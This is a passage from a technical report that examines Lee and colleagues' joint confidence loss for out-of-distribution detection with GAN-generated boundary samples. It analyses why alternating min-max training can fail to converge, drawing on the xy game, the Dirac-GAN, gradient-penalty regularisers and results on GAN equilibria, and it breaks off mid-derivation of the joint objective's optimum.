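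| Sample | D(x) | Classifier's confidence | KL divergence | Generator's loss, β = 1 | Generator's loss, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic image | 0.50 | 0.91 | 1.85 | 1.16 | −0.51 |
| Boundary sample | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.03 | −0.33 | −0.35 |
| Noise | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

At β = 1, the boundary sample has the lowest loss. At β = 0.1, the realistic image has the lowest loss, because the penalty on its high confidence is small. At β = 0, the game is an ordinary GAN. Without the GAN terms, noise would have the lowest loss. Lee and colleagues kept those terms because purely noisy samples would help the classifier little. The weight β therefore controls how close the samples come to the data, as *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2019) also describes it.

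The earlier version of the paper had a further term, the negative entropy of the generated distribution, to discourage mode collapse. Lee and colleagues approximated it with the pull-away term, which Dai and colleagues had computed on features. Here it applies to the generated samples themselves:

$$PT = \frac{1}{M(M-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \sum_{j \ne i} \left( \frac{G(z_i)^\top G(z_j)}{\|G(z_i)\| \, \|G(z_j)\|} \right)^2$$

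M is the number of samples in the batch. The term is 1 if all the samples point in the same direction and 0 if they are all orthogonal. Lee and colleagues dropped the term from the objective they presented at ICLR, so no part of the published loss directly counteracts mode collapse.

### The generator with a fixed classifier

Lee and colleagues trained the generator on points from two Gaussian distributions in the plane to see where its samples would fall. All the networks had two hidden layers of 500 units, and β was 1. An ordinary GAN produced samples in the dense parts of the data, while the modified GAN produced them around the edge.

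They repeated the comparison on MNIST with DCGANs, a common type of GAN built from convolutional layers. The modified generator's images looked less like digits than the ordinary GAN's, though some still resembled new digits. They reported no measurement of how many samples fell in low-density regions, which is hard to judge by eye for images.

In both demonstrations, the classifier had finished training on the data and other outliers before the generator started. For the two Gaussians, these outliers were points from the square [−10, 10]² around the data, and for MNIST, they were Gaussian noise images. The classifier's output could therefore guide where the generator placed its samples, at least in the plane. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019) also describes this classifier as pretrained on outliers close to the data. In that paper's own trials of the method,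 the generated samples did not follow the entire boundary, even after much tuning.

The pretraining already solves the problem that the generator is meant to solve. In two dimensions, uniform sampling can easily find the edge of the data, which gives the generator a reliable classifier to follow. In an image space, uniform sampling does not provide such nearby outliers. The demonstrations therefore show that the modified loss can produce boundary samples with a suitable fixed classifier, but not that a classifier and generator can find the boundary together from scratch.

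### The joint objective and its three updates

Joint training replaces the fixed classifier with one that learns at the same time. Lee and colleagues combined the two losses into the joint confidence loss:

$$\min_G \max_D \min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim p_{in}}[-\log P_\theta(y \mid x)] + \beta \, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_G}[KL(U \,\|\, P_\theta(\cdot \mid x))] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{in}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_G}[\log(1 - D(x))]$$

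The first two terms are the confidence loss with $p_G$ in place of $p_{out}$. The last three are the modified GAN loss. The KL term belongs to both, and the networks act on the whole as follows:

| Part of the objective | Classifier | Generator | Discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on ID data | lowers it | no effect | no effect |
| KL penalty on generated samples | lowers it | lowers it | no effect |
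| GAN terms | no effect | lowers them | raises them |

The classifier and the generator both lower the KL penalty: the classifier flattens its predictions on the current samples, and the generator moves the samples to where the predictions are already flat. The generator's opponent is the discriminator, the only network that raises any part of the objective. This differs from the setup of Salimans and colleagues, in which the classifier was also the discriminator.

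A 2018 follow-up, *Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples*, also uses the shared term to place the generator's samples at the edge of the data and to regularise the classifier.

Algorithm 1 of the paper updates the networks in turn, each time holding the other two fixed. One round has three steps:

1. **Discriminator.** Draw M noise vectors and M training images. Change D by a gradient step that raises the average of log D(x) + log(1 − D(G(z))).
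2. **Generator.** Draw M new noise vectors. Change G by a gradient step that lowers the average of log(1 − D(G(z))) + β KL(U ‖ P(· | G(z))). In the earlier version, this step also lowers the pull-away term.
3. **Classifier.** Draw M new noise vectors and M labelled training images. Change θ by a gradient step that lowers the average of −log P(y | x) + β KL(U ‖ P(· | G(z))).

The Algorithmic Intelligence Lab (2018), where Lee worked at KAIST, grouped the first two steps in its slides on the method, so that training alternates between the GAN and the classifier.

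In the second step, the gradient passes through the discriminator and the classifier to the generated image, and from there to the generator's parameters. Suppose a generated image is half cat and half dog, and the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.8. The discriminator's part of the gradient makes the image more like a real photograph, while the classifier's part makes it less recognisable as a cat. In the third step, the image stays fixed and the classifier learns to give all the classes more equal probabilities for it.

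Lee and colleagues pointed out in the published version that once the classifier gives flat predictions on everything outside the data, the KL penalty is about zero for all such samples, wherever they lie. Only the GAN terms can then keep the samples near the data. If those terms pull a sample into a dense region, the cross-entropy trains the classifier to predict confidently there, while the penalty trains it to give a flat prediction.

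### Results on images

Lee and colleagues' image experiments combined VGG-13 with a DCGAN and trained both on ID data only. With LSUN as the OOD inputs, the published TNR rose from 14.0% to 39.1% for the CIFAR-10 classifier and from 46.3% to 98.9% for the SVHN classifier. The Algorithmic Intelligence Lab's slides give the same figures, but the earlier version of the paper reported 49.1% and 99.9% instead of 39.1% and 98.9%. That version included the pull-away term, but no experiment isolates the term's effect.

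The improvement on CIFAR-10 matters more because real SVHN outliers had made detection worse there, while generated outliers nearly tripled the TNR. The detector was still weak, accepting 61% of the LSUN photographs as CIFAR-10 images at this threshold.

ODIN achieved part of the improvement without retraining. When Lee and colleagues applied it to the ordinarily trained classifiers, its TNR on LSUN was 20.8% for CIFAR-10 and 86.4% for SVHN. Joint training with a simple confidence threshold did better in both cases, but its margin for SVHN was much smaller than in the main comparison. ODIN needs only a trained classifier, so it can also be combined with joint training, and Lee and colleagues reported results for that combination.

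Lee and colleagues wrote that the joint loss outperformed the confidence loss with real outliers, and called this remarkable because the joint loss needs no second dataset. This is true for CIFAR-10, but for SVHN, real CIFAR-10 outliers gave a slightly higher TNR on LSUN (100.0%) than the joint loss did (98.9%). The experiments do support the claim that generated outliers can be useful when the available real ones are a poor match for the test inputs.

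### An ordinary GAN as the source of outliers

Lee and colleagues also trained classifiers with the confidence loss on samples from an ordinary GAN trained beforehand. In theory, this should be a bad choice. A perfect ordinary GAN has $p_G = p_{in}$, so its samples would lower confidence on ID inputs, where it should stay high, without constraining predictions elsewhere. With β = 1 and ten classes, the formula for the best classifier gives a confidence of 0.55 on all unambiguous ID inputs.

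In practice, these samples were "often (but not always) useful" for detection. Lee and colleagues explained that a real GAN is imperfect and probably generates a few samples in low-density regions. The joint loss still did better in every case they tested. They showed these detection results only in a bar chart, so the exact size of the advantage is hard to determine.

The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the modified generator loss. The ordinary GAN was fixed while the classifier trained, whereas the joint generator kept changing, so the jointly trained classifier saw outliers from a succession of generators. Some of its advantage could come from that variety and some from the KL term, which is meant to move samples to the boundary. Training an ordinary GAN alongside the classifier, with no KL term in the generator's loss, would separate the two explanations, but the paper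 does not include this experiment.

### Accuracy and pixel sensitivity

None of the training methods reduced the accuracy on the known classes:

| Training method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | SVHN accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 80.14% | 93.82% |
| Confidence loss, ordinary GAN samples | 80.27% | 94.08% |
| Joint confidence loss | 80.60% | 94.05% |
| Confidence loss, real outliers | 80.56% | 94.23% |

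The differences are too small to show that outliers improve accuracy, but small enough to ease the concern that the penalty might reduce it. However, the CIFAR-10 classifier was not strong. Dai and colleagues' semi-supervised network had reached 85.6% with 4,000 labelled images, while this classifier used 50,000.

A weak classifier also leaves more room for improvement in detection. With ordinary training, the CIFAR-10 network had an AUROC of 39.6% on Tiny ImageNet, which is worse than guessing, so on average it was more confident on the unfamiliar images than on the familiar ones. With ODIN, the same network reached 74.1%. AlexNet classified less accurately but reached 59.2% with the simple detector. An increase over the VGG-13 baseline may therefore partly reflect that baseline's unusually poor starting point.

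Lee and colleagues also mapped how strongly each pixel affected the winning class. After ordinary training, the maps showed sharp patterns for both ID and OOD images, but after training with the confidence loss, they did so only for ID images. This agrees with the detection results but adds little independent evidence, since a network whose predictions are flat across a region must be insensitive to small changes within it.

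All these experiments use the uniform distribution as the target for outliers, so the classifier keeps K outputs and existing threshold detectors work unchanged. The published appendix also includes an experiment with a reject class. The appendix text lists SVHN as the in-distribution data, but the figures in the table are for CIFAR-10.

### How the settings were chosen

Lee and colleagues trained the joint method without OOD images but used them for tuning. For each OOD dataset, they set aside 1,000 randomly chosen images to select the weight β, the batch size and the learning rate. They considered 21 values of β from 0 to 2, two batch sizes and three learning rates, for 126 possible combinations, and chose the one with the lowest detection error on those images.

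Lee and colleagues selected β, which determines where the generator puts its samples, using examples of the inputs that the detector would later face. This weakens one of the main arguments for generated outliers, their claim that sampling near the ID data works "without any assumption on testing out-of-distribution". Someone who deploys a classifier does not usually have examples of those inputs, and the experiments do not show how well joint training would perform with a β chosen from ID data alone.

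The paper also states that "the best test result is reported for each method". Its tables don't include standard deviations or averages over repeated runs. Selecting the best result favours methods whose results vary more from run to run, and GAN training is known for this. A rise from 14.0% to 39.1% is probably too large to come from selection alone. Smaller differences, such as those between the joint loss and the ordinary GAN, are harder to interpret.

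### The convergence claim

Algorithm 1 repeats the three updates until convergence. Lee and colleagues justified this in one sentence: "Since the algorithm monotonically decreases the objective function, it is guaranteed to converge." They gave no separate proof. In the image experiments, training stopped after a fixed 100 epochs (passes through the training data).

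## Why alternating training can fail to settle

The convergence claim relies on the argument that a quantity must level off if it has a lower limit and every update lowers it. Algorithm 1's updates do not all lower the same quantity. Even if they did, a loss that levels off would not show that the networks' parameters approach a fixed point.

### The monotone-decrease argument

In Lee and colleagues' pseudocode, two of the three updates descend on the joint confidence loss, but the update to the discriminator, D, ascends. Suppose D outputs 0.5 for every image. The GAN terms then add up to 2 log 0.5, or about −1.39. If training moves D to 0.9 on real images and 0.1 on generated ones, the sum rises to 2 log 0.9, or about −0.21, which raises the joint loss by 1.18.

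A step by the classifier or generator may not lower the objective either, because each step uses a small random batch and a finite step size. For example, if a model has one parameter t and two training examples with losses (t − 1)² and (t + 1)², the average loss is lowest at t = 0. From there, a gradient step of size 0.1 on the first example alone moves t to 0.2 and raises the average loss from 1 to 1.04.

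The objective also has no lower limit, since log(1 − D(x)) tends to minus infinity as D approaches 1 on a generated sample.

Training the discriminator to its optimum before each classifier or generator update would repair part of the argument. The GAN terms would then equal twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence minus log 4, so the objective could not fall below −1.39, and small enough classifier and generator steps on the full dataset would lower it. Goodfellow and colleagues assumed such a discriminator in their original convergence proof. Nagarajan and Kolter (2017), in *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable*, point out that this proof also updates the distributions directly instead of the network parameters. Algorithm 1 takes only one discriminator step per round, which does not guarantee an optimal discriminator.

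The repaired argument would still concern only the value of the loss, which can converge while the parameters do not. For example, gradient descent on the loss e<sup>−t</sup> increases t forever while the loss approaches 0. Cross-entropy behaves similarly once a classifier labels all its training images correctly, because scaling up the logits always lowers the loss a little further.

A GAN's samples can also change greatly while its loss curves stay flat. In the teaching notebook *GAN Training Pitfalls*, Fuge (2025) trained small GANs on a ring of Gaussian clusters in the plane. In one run, the generator had ten times the discriminator's learning rate. In another, the discriminator learned faster, but spectral normalisation, which rescales each layer's weights, limited how steeply its output could change.

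| Run | Epoch | Discriminator loss | Generator loss | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster generator | 40 | 1.346 | 0.751 | 0.015 |
| Faster generator | 80 | 1.368 | 0.716 | 0.650 |
| Faster generator | 120 | 1.370 | 0.731 | 0.343 |
| Spectral normalisation | 40 | 1.370 | 0.703 | 4.585 |
| Spectral normalisation | 80 | 1.373 | 0.700 | 4.537 |
| Spectral normalisation | 120 | 1.376 | 0.699 | 4.660 |

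At the ideal equilibrium, where D is 1/2 everywhere, these two losses would be 1.386 and 0.693. Both runs come close to those values, but the first run's samples are far less diverse than the second's and keep changing. These are single runs on a toy problem, but they show that the losses can be near their equilibrium values even when training has not reached equilibrium.

### The game xy

The simplest example of alternating training that never settles has two numbers in place of the networks:

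$$\min_x \max_y \; xy$$

One player changes x to lower the product, and the other changes y to raise it. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0. With step size η, simultaneous gradient steps are

$$x_{\text{new}} = x - \eta y, \qquad y_{\text{new}} = y + \eta x$$

Squaring and adding the two gives

$$x_{\text{new}}^2 + y_{\text{new}}^2 = (1 + \eta^2)(x^2 + y^2)$$

Each step therefore multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by √(1 + η²). At η = 0.1 the factor is √1.01, which compounds to 1.64 over 100 steps. A smaller step size slows the outward spiral but does not reverse it.

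In alternating training, y responds to the new value of x:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x - \eta y, \qquad y_{\text{new}} = y + \eta x_{\text{new}}$$

Substituting these into x² + y² − ηxy shows that it never changes. For η below 2, its level curves are ellipses around the origin, so the players circle on one ellipse and never approach the solution. Starting from (1, 0) with η = 0.1, their distance from the origin stays between 0.976 and 1.026, and one circuit takes about 63 steps. The objective xy rises and falls twice per circuit, between about −0.48 and 0.53.

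Some other update rules do converge in this game. The extra-gradient method takes a trial step, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient from the original point. At η = 0.1, this shrinks the distance to 61% of its starting value over 100 steps. However, Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020) note in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms* that random batches can undo this advantage unless the method has further safeguards, such as variance reduction.

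### The Dirac-GAN

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, showed that the same circling occurs in an actual GAN. All the real data in their Dirac-GAN lie at the point 0. The generator has one parameter, g, and always outputs the number g. The discriminator also has one parameter, a slope d, and estimates the probability that x is real as

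$$D(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-dx}}$$

It always outputs 1/2 on the real data. The GAN objective reduces to

$$V(g, d) = -\log 2 - \log(1 + e^{gd})$$

which the generator lowers and the discriminator raises. The only equilibrium is g = d = 0. With very small steps, g changes at the rate D(g)·d and d at the rate −D(g)·g. The rate of change of g² + d² is then 2D(g)·gd − 2D(g)·gd, which is 0, so the parameters move around a circle.

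Suppose training starts at g = 1 and d = 0. The discriminator's slope turns negative, making its output higher at 0 than at 1, and this moves the generator towards the data. But the slope is steepest when the generator reaches 0, so the generator moves past the data. The slope returns to zero only when g reaches −1, and the process then repeats in the opposite direction.

The eigenvalues of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of these rates, describe the motion near the equilibrium. A negative real part means that the parameters approach the equilibrium, a positive one that they move away, and an imaginary part that they rotate. For the Dirac-GAN the matrix and its eigenvalues are

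$$\begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1/2 \\ -1/2 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \lambda = \pm \frac{i}{2}$$

The real parts of the eigenvalues are zero, so near the equilibrium the game behaves like one with objective xy, at half the speed. Mescheder and colleagues proved that simultaneous steps of any size move the parameters further from the equilibrium. With alternating steps, they observed stable cycles and no sign of convergence. Extra discriminator steps per round do not make the parameters converge.

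The Dirac-GAN is also a counterexample to the repaired version of the monotone-decrease argument. For any g other than 0, no optimal discriminator exists, because a steeper slope always separates the generated point from the data a little better. As the slope becomes infinitely steep, the objective approaches −log 2, or about −0.69, for every nonzero g. At g = 0, it is −1.39. In this limit, the generator has no gradient to follow, however close the generated point is to the data.

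Real images probably occupy a thin, low-dimensional part of the space of all images. Mescheder and colleagues argue that the same problem can arise there as with a single data point, because even if the generator matches the data exactly, the ordinary GAN loss does not make the discriminator flat in the directions that lead off this set. A remaining slope in those directions moves the generated samples away from the data.

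### Regularisers that restore local convergence

The Dirac-GAN suggests adding friction to the discriminator. Mescheder and colleagues proposed two penalties on its slope. R<sub>1</sub> measures the slope on real data and R<sub>2</sub> on generated samples:

$$R_1 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{in}} \|\nabla_x s(x)\|^2, \qquad R_2 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_G} \|\nabla_x s(x)\|^2$$

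Here s(x) is the discriminator's output before it becomes a probability, and γ is the weight of the penalty. In the Dirac-GAN, s(x) = dx, so both penalties equal γd²/2 and the eigenvalues become

$$\lambda = -\frac{\gamma}{2} \pm \sqrt{\frac{\gamma^2}{4} - \frac{1}{4}}$$

At γ = 0.6 the eigenvalues are −0.3 ± 0.4i, so the parameters spiral inwards. At γ = 1 both are −0.5 and the rotation disappears. Too much regularisation slows convergence, because at γ = 2.6 the eigenvalues are −0.1 and −2.5, and the parameters approach equilibrium slowly in the direction of the −0.1 eigenvalue.

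Instance noise, which adds Gaussian noise to the data points, also makes the real parts of the eigenvalues negative. But with a boundary generator, the noise would blur the edge that the samples are supposed to follow.

Mescheder and colleagues compared these and other methods in two settings. "Yes" in this table means that training converges if it starts close enough to the equilibrium and uses small enough steps:

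| Training method | Data and samples spread through the whole space | They may lie on thin surfaces |
|---|---|---|
| Original GAN | yes | no |
| Wasserstein GAN | no | no |
| Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty | no | no |
| DRAGAN | yes | no |
| Instance noise | yes | yes |
| Consensus optimisation | yes | yes |
| R<sub>1</sub>, R<sub>2</sub> or the earlier penalty they simplify | yes | yes |

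The Wasserstein GAN replaces the logarithmic loss with the difference between the discriminator's average outputs on real and generated data, and limits the discriminator's slope. Training can still fail to converge when the discriminator takes a fixed number of steps per round. Adding the Wasserstein gradient penalty does not restore convergence in this setting, because it pushes the slope towards 1 even when the generator already matches the data. DRAGAN's penalty also pushes the slope towards a nonzero value. Consensus optimisation penalises large gradients of the losses with respect to both networks' parameters.

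The general theorem for R<sub>1</sub> and R<sub>2</sub> assumes that the generator can reproduce the data distribution exactly and that the discriminator can detect any deviation from it. It also requires the loss to have suitable curvature at the equilibrium.

In tests on two-dimensional data, training with either of the two penalties did only slightly better than unregularised training. But on large image datasets such as ImageNet, unregularised training quickly led to mode collapse, while training with R<sub>1</sub> remained stable.

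### Convergence theorems and their assumptions

Nagarajan and Kolter had proved a more optimistic result a year earlier. Near a suitable equilibrium, an ordinary GAN with very small simultaneous updates converges at an exponential rate. Their Jacobian, with the discriminator's parameters first, has the form

$$\begin{bmatrix} -Q & P \\ -P^\top & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

Q damps the discriminator's updates. The generator has no damping of its own, but the discriminator's damping is enough for training to converge if it acts in every direction and every change in the generator's parameters affects the discriminator's gradient. If this condition fails only along a set of equivalent equilibria, training converges to that set.

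The main version of the theorem also assumes that the generator matches the data exactly and that every nearby generator produces samples in the same region as the data. The Dirac-GAN violates the second assumption, because a small change in g moves the generated point off the data. The friction also vanishes, because the discriminator's output at 0 is the same for every d.

Nagarajan and Kolter also showed that a Wasserstein GAN can cycle forever. They restored its local stability by adding to the generator's loss a penalty on the size of the discriminator's gradient. They emphasise that their results do not show that an equilibrium exists or that training will come near one.

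Different learning rates can also help. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, gave the discriminator and the generator separate rates. If the generator changes slowly enough, the discriminator can almost finish adapting to it at each stage. They proved convergence to a local equilibrium, with probability 1, under these assumptions:

- Both learning rates shrink towards zero at suitable speeds, and the generator's becomes negligible relative to the discriminator's.
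- The gradients change smoothly with the parameters. ReLU networks do not satisfy this.
- Random batches cause gradient errors that average to zero and have bounded variance.
- For each fixed generator, the discriminator approaches a local optimum that varies smoothly with the generator. The generator, in turn, approaches a local optimum when the discriminator keeps up with it.
- All parameters stay bounded.

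The Dirac-GAN violates the fourth assumption because it has no optimal discriminator unless g = 0. Mescheder and colleagues found that separate learning rates did not help it converge.

The local results of Nagarajan and Kolter and of Mescheder and colleagues also apply poorly to boundary samples because both describe an equilibrium at which the generator reproduces the data, and the joint confidence loss is meant to keep the generator away from that point. Nagarajan and Kolter extend their result to generators that cannot match the data, but the extension requires a discriminator that is linear in its parameters and cannot distinguish generated samples from real ones. Boundary samples that the discriminator can recognise as generated do not meet the second condition.

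### Games without an equilibrium

If the generator cannot match the data, an equilibrium may not exist. Farnia and Ozdaglar proved this in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (2020) for Gaussian data with standard deviation σ > 1 and a linear generator that can shift its Gaussian noise but cannot stretch it. Their result covers the original GAN with an unrestricted discriminator and noise of the same dimension as the data.

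In a one-dimensional case with σ = 2, the closest the generator can come to the data is a Gaussian centred on 0 with standard deviation 1. The optimal discriminator against it outputs 0.33 at 0, 0.69 at 2 and 0.94 at 3, because real data are more common than generated samples far from the centre. With that discriminator fixed, the generator improves its loss by shifting all its samples outwards. But this puts many samples where real data are rare, and a new discriminator would penalise them.

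Whether a GAN has an equilibrium depends on the assumptions. Farnia and Ozdaglar showed that one exists for two Wasserstein GANs if the data have a narrower spread than the noise and the generator can stretch the noise but not shrink it.

They also tested whether trained GANs had reached an equilibrium. They trained three common types on each of two datasets, handwritten digits and photographs of faces, for 200,000 generator steps. They then froze the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000 steps, which could not have lowered the generator's loss at an equilibrium. The loss fell rapidly in all six cases, so none of the GANs had reached one. The images also lost their quality completely, because the generators had depended on a discriminator that kept adapting to them.

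Farnia and Ozdaglar therefore proposed a proximal equilibrium, in which the discriminator can adjust within a limited range when the generator changes. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) describes this as a spectrum that runs from an ordinary equilibrium, where the discriminator cannot respond to a change in the generator, to one where it can respond freely.

### Cycles that attract the training

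The circles in xy are fragile, since a small change to the game or the algorithm can turn them into spirals. Hsieh and colleagues showed that a small change can also create a cycle that attracts nearby parameters. They altered the game to

$$\min_x \max_y \; xy + \varepsilon\left(\frac{y^2}{2} - \frac{y^4}{4}\right)$$

with a small positive ε. The added term pushes the players outwards near the origin, where y² exceeds y⁴ on average, and inwards further away. The two effects balance at a radius of about √(4/3), or 1.15. The players therefore approach this cycle, although no point on it has a zero gradient.

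Changing the algorithm does not help much. Hsieh and colleagues proved that when training starts near such an attracting cycle, with small enough steps, it converges to the cycle with high probability. The result applies to simultaneous and alternating gradient steps, the extra-gradient method, and averages of successive parameters. The proof assumes a smooth objective, step sizes that shrink towards zero, gradient noise with zero mean and bounded variance, and parameters that stay bounded. In their simulations, the popular optimiser Adam also failed on this game.

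In another example from Hsieh and colleagues, the game has a stable solution, but a repelling cycle surrounds it and keeps most training runs from reaching it. In ordinary minimisation, by contrast, stochastic gradient descent converges to points where the gradient is zero, under standard assumptions. Hsieh and colleagues present their games as a warning, not as a diagnosis of GANs, and write that it is an open question whether such cycles occur in large-scale GAN training.

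### A regularised loss from 2025

Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, combined the slope penalties with a relativistic loss. A standard discriminator judges each image separately, so the generator can lower its loss by moving all its samples just past a single boundary, which is one route to mode collapse. The relativistic discriminator instead compares each generated image with a real one:

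$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{z,\, x \sim p_{in}} \big[ -\log(1 + e^{-(s(G(z)) - s(x))}) \big]$$

In their sign convention, a higher s marks an image as generated. Huang and colleagues proved that this loss does not always converge without regularisation. With R<sub>1</sub> or R<sub>2</sub> regularisation, it converges near the equilibrium under assumptions similar to those of Mescheder and colleagues.

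They tested the loss on StackedMNIST, which combines three digits per image and so has 1,000 kinds of image. The KL divergence in the table compares the frequencies of these kinds in the generated and real data, and lower is better:

| Loss | Kinds of image generated | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Relativistic, R<sub>1</sub> and R<sub>2</sub> | 1,000 | 0.078 |
| Original, R<sub>1</sub> and R<sub>2</sub> | 693 | 0.927 |
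| Relativistic, R<sub>1</sub> only | training diverged | – |
| Original, R<sub>1</sub> only | training diverged | – |

The theorem covers R<sub>1</sub> alone, but training with R<sub>1</sub> alone diverged for both losses. For the relativistic loss, changing the penalty weight from 0.1 to 100 did not help. In the diverging runs, the discriminator's slope on generated images exploded. Huang and colleagues explained that early in training the generator is far from the equilibrium, so a penalty on real images barely affects that slope.

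The two penalties together stabilised the training, but full coverage of the data came from the relativistic loss. Variety also matters for training outliers, because a generator that misses part of the data's edge gives the classifier no examples there. However, Huang and colleagues measured coverage of the data rather than of its edge, and their loss has no term that moves samples towards regions of low density.

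Some newer theorems assume more about the game. *Global Convergence to Nash Equilibrium in Nonconvex General-Sum Games* (2026) relies on an "n-sided PL condition", which applies to any number of players. A loss F with minimum F* satisfies the basic Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition if, for some μ > 0,

$$\|\nabla F\|^2 \ge 2\mu\,(F - F^*)$$

so the gradient vanishes only at a minimum. The n-sided version applies this to each player's loss with the other players held fixed. The game xy does not satisfy it, because for y = 1 the product has no minimum over x.

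Other results from 2026 are negative. *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games* (2026) studies games where only the maximising player satisfies the PŁ condition. *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026) concerns problems with only two dimensions. CLS is a class of search problems that always have a solution but have no known efficient general algorithm.

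### From two networks to three

The theorems about GANs cover two networks, but the failures they describe carry over to joint training, which has three. Suppose a dataset has two classes and each label is set by a coin flip. The classifier's best prediction on the data is then 50/50, and the KL penalty is lowest at the same prediction everywhere else. If the classifier already predicts 50/50 everywhere, the penalty is zero for every generated sample, and its average gradient is also zero. The generator and discriminator then train as an ordinary GAN and can fail to converge in the same ways.

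If all the real data lie at one point, this setup is the Dirac-GAN. If the data are Gaussian and the generator has the limits that Farnia and Ozdaglar imposed, no equilibrium exists. A convergence guarantee without assumptions must cover datasets with random labels, even though they have no practical use. Something similar can happen with useful labels once the classifier's predictions are flat everywhere outside the data, so that only the GAN terms still move the samples there.

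The analysis by Hsieh and colleagues also applies to three networks, because it does not depend on how many networks are on each side. The classifier and the generator descend on the same joint objective, so one can combine their parameters into x and let y stand for the discriminator's. Updating the two parts of x in turn should add only the same kind of small error that the analysis already allows for in alternating updates. However, its smoothness conditions still exclude ReLU networks. One also cannot combine the parameters this way if the generator maximises log D(G(z)), as Goodfellow and colleagues suggested, because the generator then no longer descends on the joint objective.

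Among the positive results, the two-time-scale theorem is the easiest to extend to joint training with a classifier. It allows the two sides to have unrelated losses, so the classifier and discriminator can together form the fast side and the generator the slow side. For a fixed generator, neither fast network affects the other's loss. The theorem would apply if all its assumptions held for the combined system, including the one that ReLU networks violate. Nobody has proved that the local stability results for R<sub>1</sub>, R<sub>2</sub> and the relativistic loss still hold when the game includes a classifier and its KL penalty.

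### Forgetting when the generator moves on

Lee and colleagues' generator moves towards inputs on which the classifier is already unsure, and such samples may teach the classifier little. An obvious alternative is to reverse the sign of the KL penalty in the generator's loss, which trains the generator to find inputs on which the classifier is wrongly confident:

$$\min_\theta \max_G \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_G}[KL(U \,\|\, P_\theta(\cdot \mid x))]$$

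The classifier and the generator then have opposing objectives, which can produce a cycle even without a discriminator. The generator finds a region of high confidence, and the classifier learns to give flat predictions there. The generator then moves to another region, leaving no training outliers in the first. As the classifier continues to train on ID data, its confidence in the first region can rise again, and the generator eventually returns there.

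A made-up example shows how much the classifier could forget. Suppose that ten regions lie outside the data and that the generator puts its samples in one of them each round, which makes the classifier's predictions there uniform. In each of the other nine, the highest logit's lead over the rest grows by 1 per round, and the generator always moves to the region with the largest lead. It soon cycles through all ten, and the leads at the end of any round are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. In a ten-class network, half of the regions then have a confidence of at least 94%, and the region the generator left longest ago has 99.9%. The average penalty is the same in every round, so the loss curve would be flat even though the classifier never settles.

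Heusel and colleagues describe a similar risk for the discriminator: an overly fast generator "drives the discriminator steadily into new regions without capturing its gathered information". A slower generator gives the classifier more time to learn each region, but the classifier can still forget earlier ones. Keeping old samples in the training set would prevent this. The open-set methods of 2017 and 2018 avoid the cycle this way, since their final classifier trains on all the generated outliers at once. A classifier with enough capacity could also keep its predictions flat in every region, which would leave the generator no new region to move to.

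With the original sign, the discriminator can still keep the generated samples moving, as in the Dirac-GAN, even though the classifier and generator do not compete over the penalty. The classifier then stops receiving outliers from the regions the samples leave, but the movement may also help by making the outliers more varied. Which effect is stronger depends on how quickly the classifier forgets earlier outliers, so its ability to detect unfamiliar inputs may depend on when training stops.

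## What the networks settle on, and how their capacities must be balanced

Joint training can also settle in a state where the generated samples no longer help. We can find such states by assuming that all three networks have unlimited capacity and that the classifier and discriminator adapt fully to each generator. With generated samples as the outliers, the best classifier for the confidence loss still averages the true class probabilities and the uniform distribution, now with weights $p_{in}(x)$ and $\beta\, p_G(x)$. In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) proved an equivalent formula for any distribution of training outliers and showed that the classifier's confidence then combines the probability that the input is in-distribution with how clearly it belongs to one class.

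For example, with ten classes and β = 1, the confidence is 0.46 at an input where real data are nine times as dense as outliers but two classes are equally likely. It is 0.55 at a second input, where real data and outliers are equally dense and the class is clear. A confidence threshold would reject the first input before the second, although the first has a 90% probability of being in-distribution and the second only 50%.

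### What the joint objective favours

Lee and colleagues did not work out which generator minimises the joint confidence loss, so the calculation here is original to this report. It assumes ten classes, β = 1 and images whose class is never in doubt. Total loss is measured relative to −log 4, the lowest value the GAN terms can reach.

If the generator copies the data exactly, the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.55 and each of the others 0.05. The cross-entropy is −log 0.55, or about 0.60. The KL penalty is 0.1 × log(0.1/0.55) + 0.9 × log(0.1/0.05), or about 0.45. The GAN terms are at their minimum, so the total is 1.05.

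If the generator puts all its samples outside the data, the classifier can be certain on real images and give uniform predictions on generated ones, which makes both the cross-entropy and the penalty zero. But the discriminator then separates the two groups perfectly, which puts the GAN terms 2 log 2 above their minimum. Measured from that minimum, the total loss is 1.39. The ideal objective is therefore lower for a generator that ruins the classifier's confidence than for one that leaves it intact.

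Comparing two generators does not locate the global optimum, but at β = 1 one can find it. Write u for the ratio $p_G(x)/(K\,p_{in}(x))$. After substituting the best classifier and discriminator, the terms containing $p_{in} + p_G$ cancel, and the total becomes

$$2\log 2 + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{in}}\big[u \log u - (1+u)\log(1+u)\big]$$

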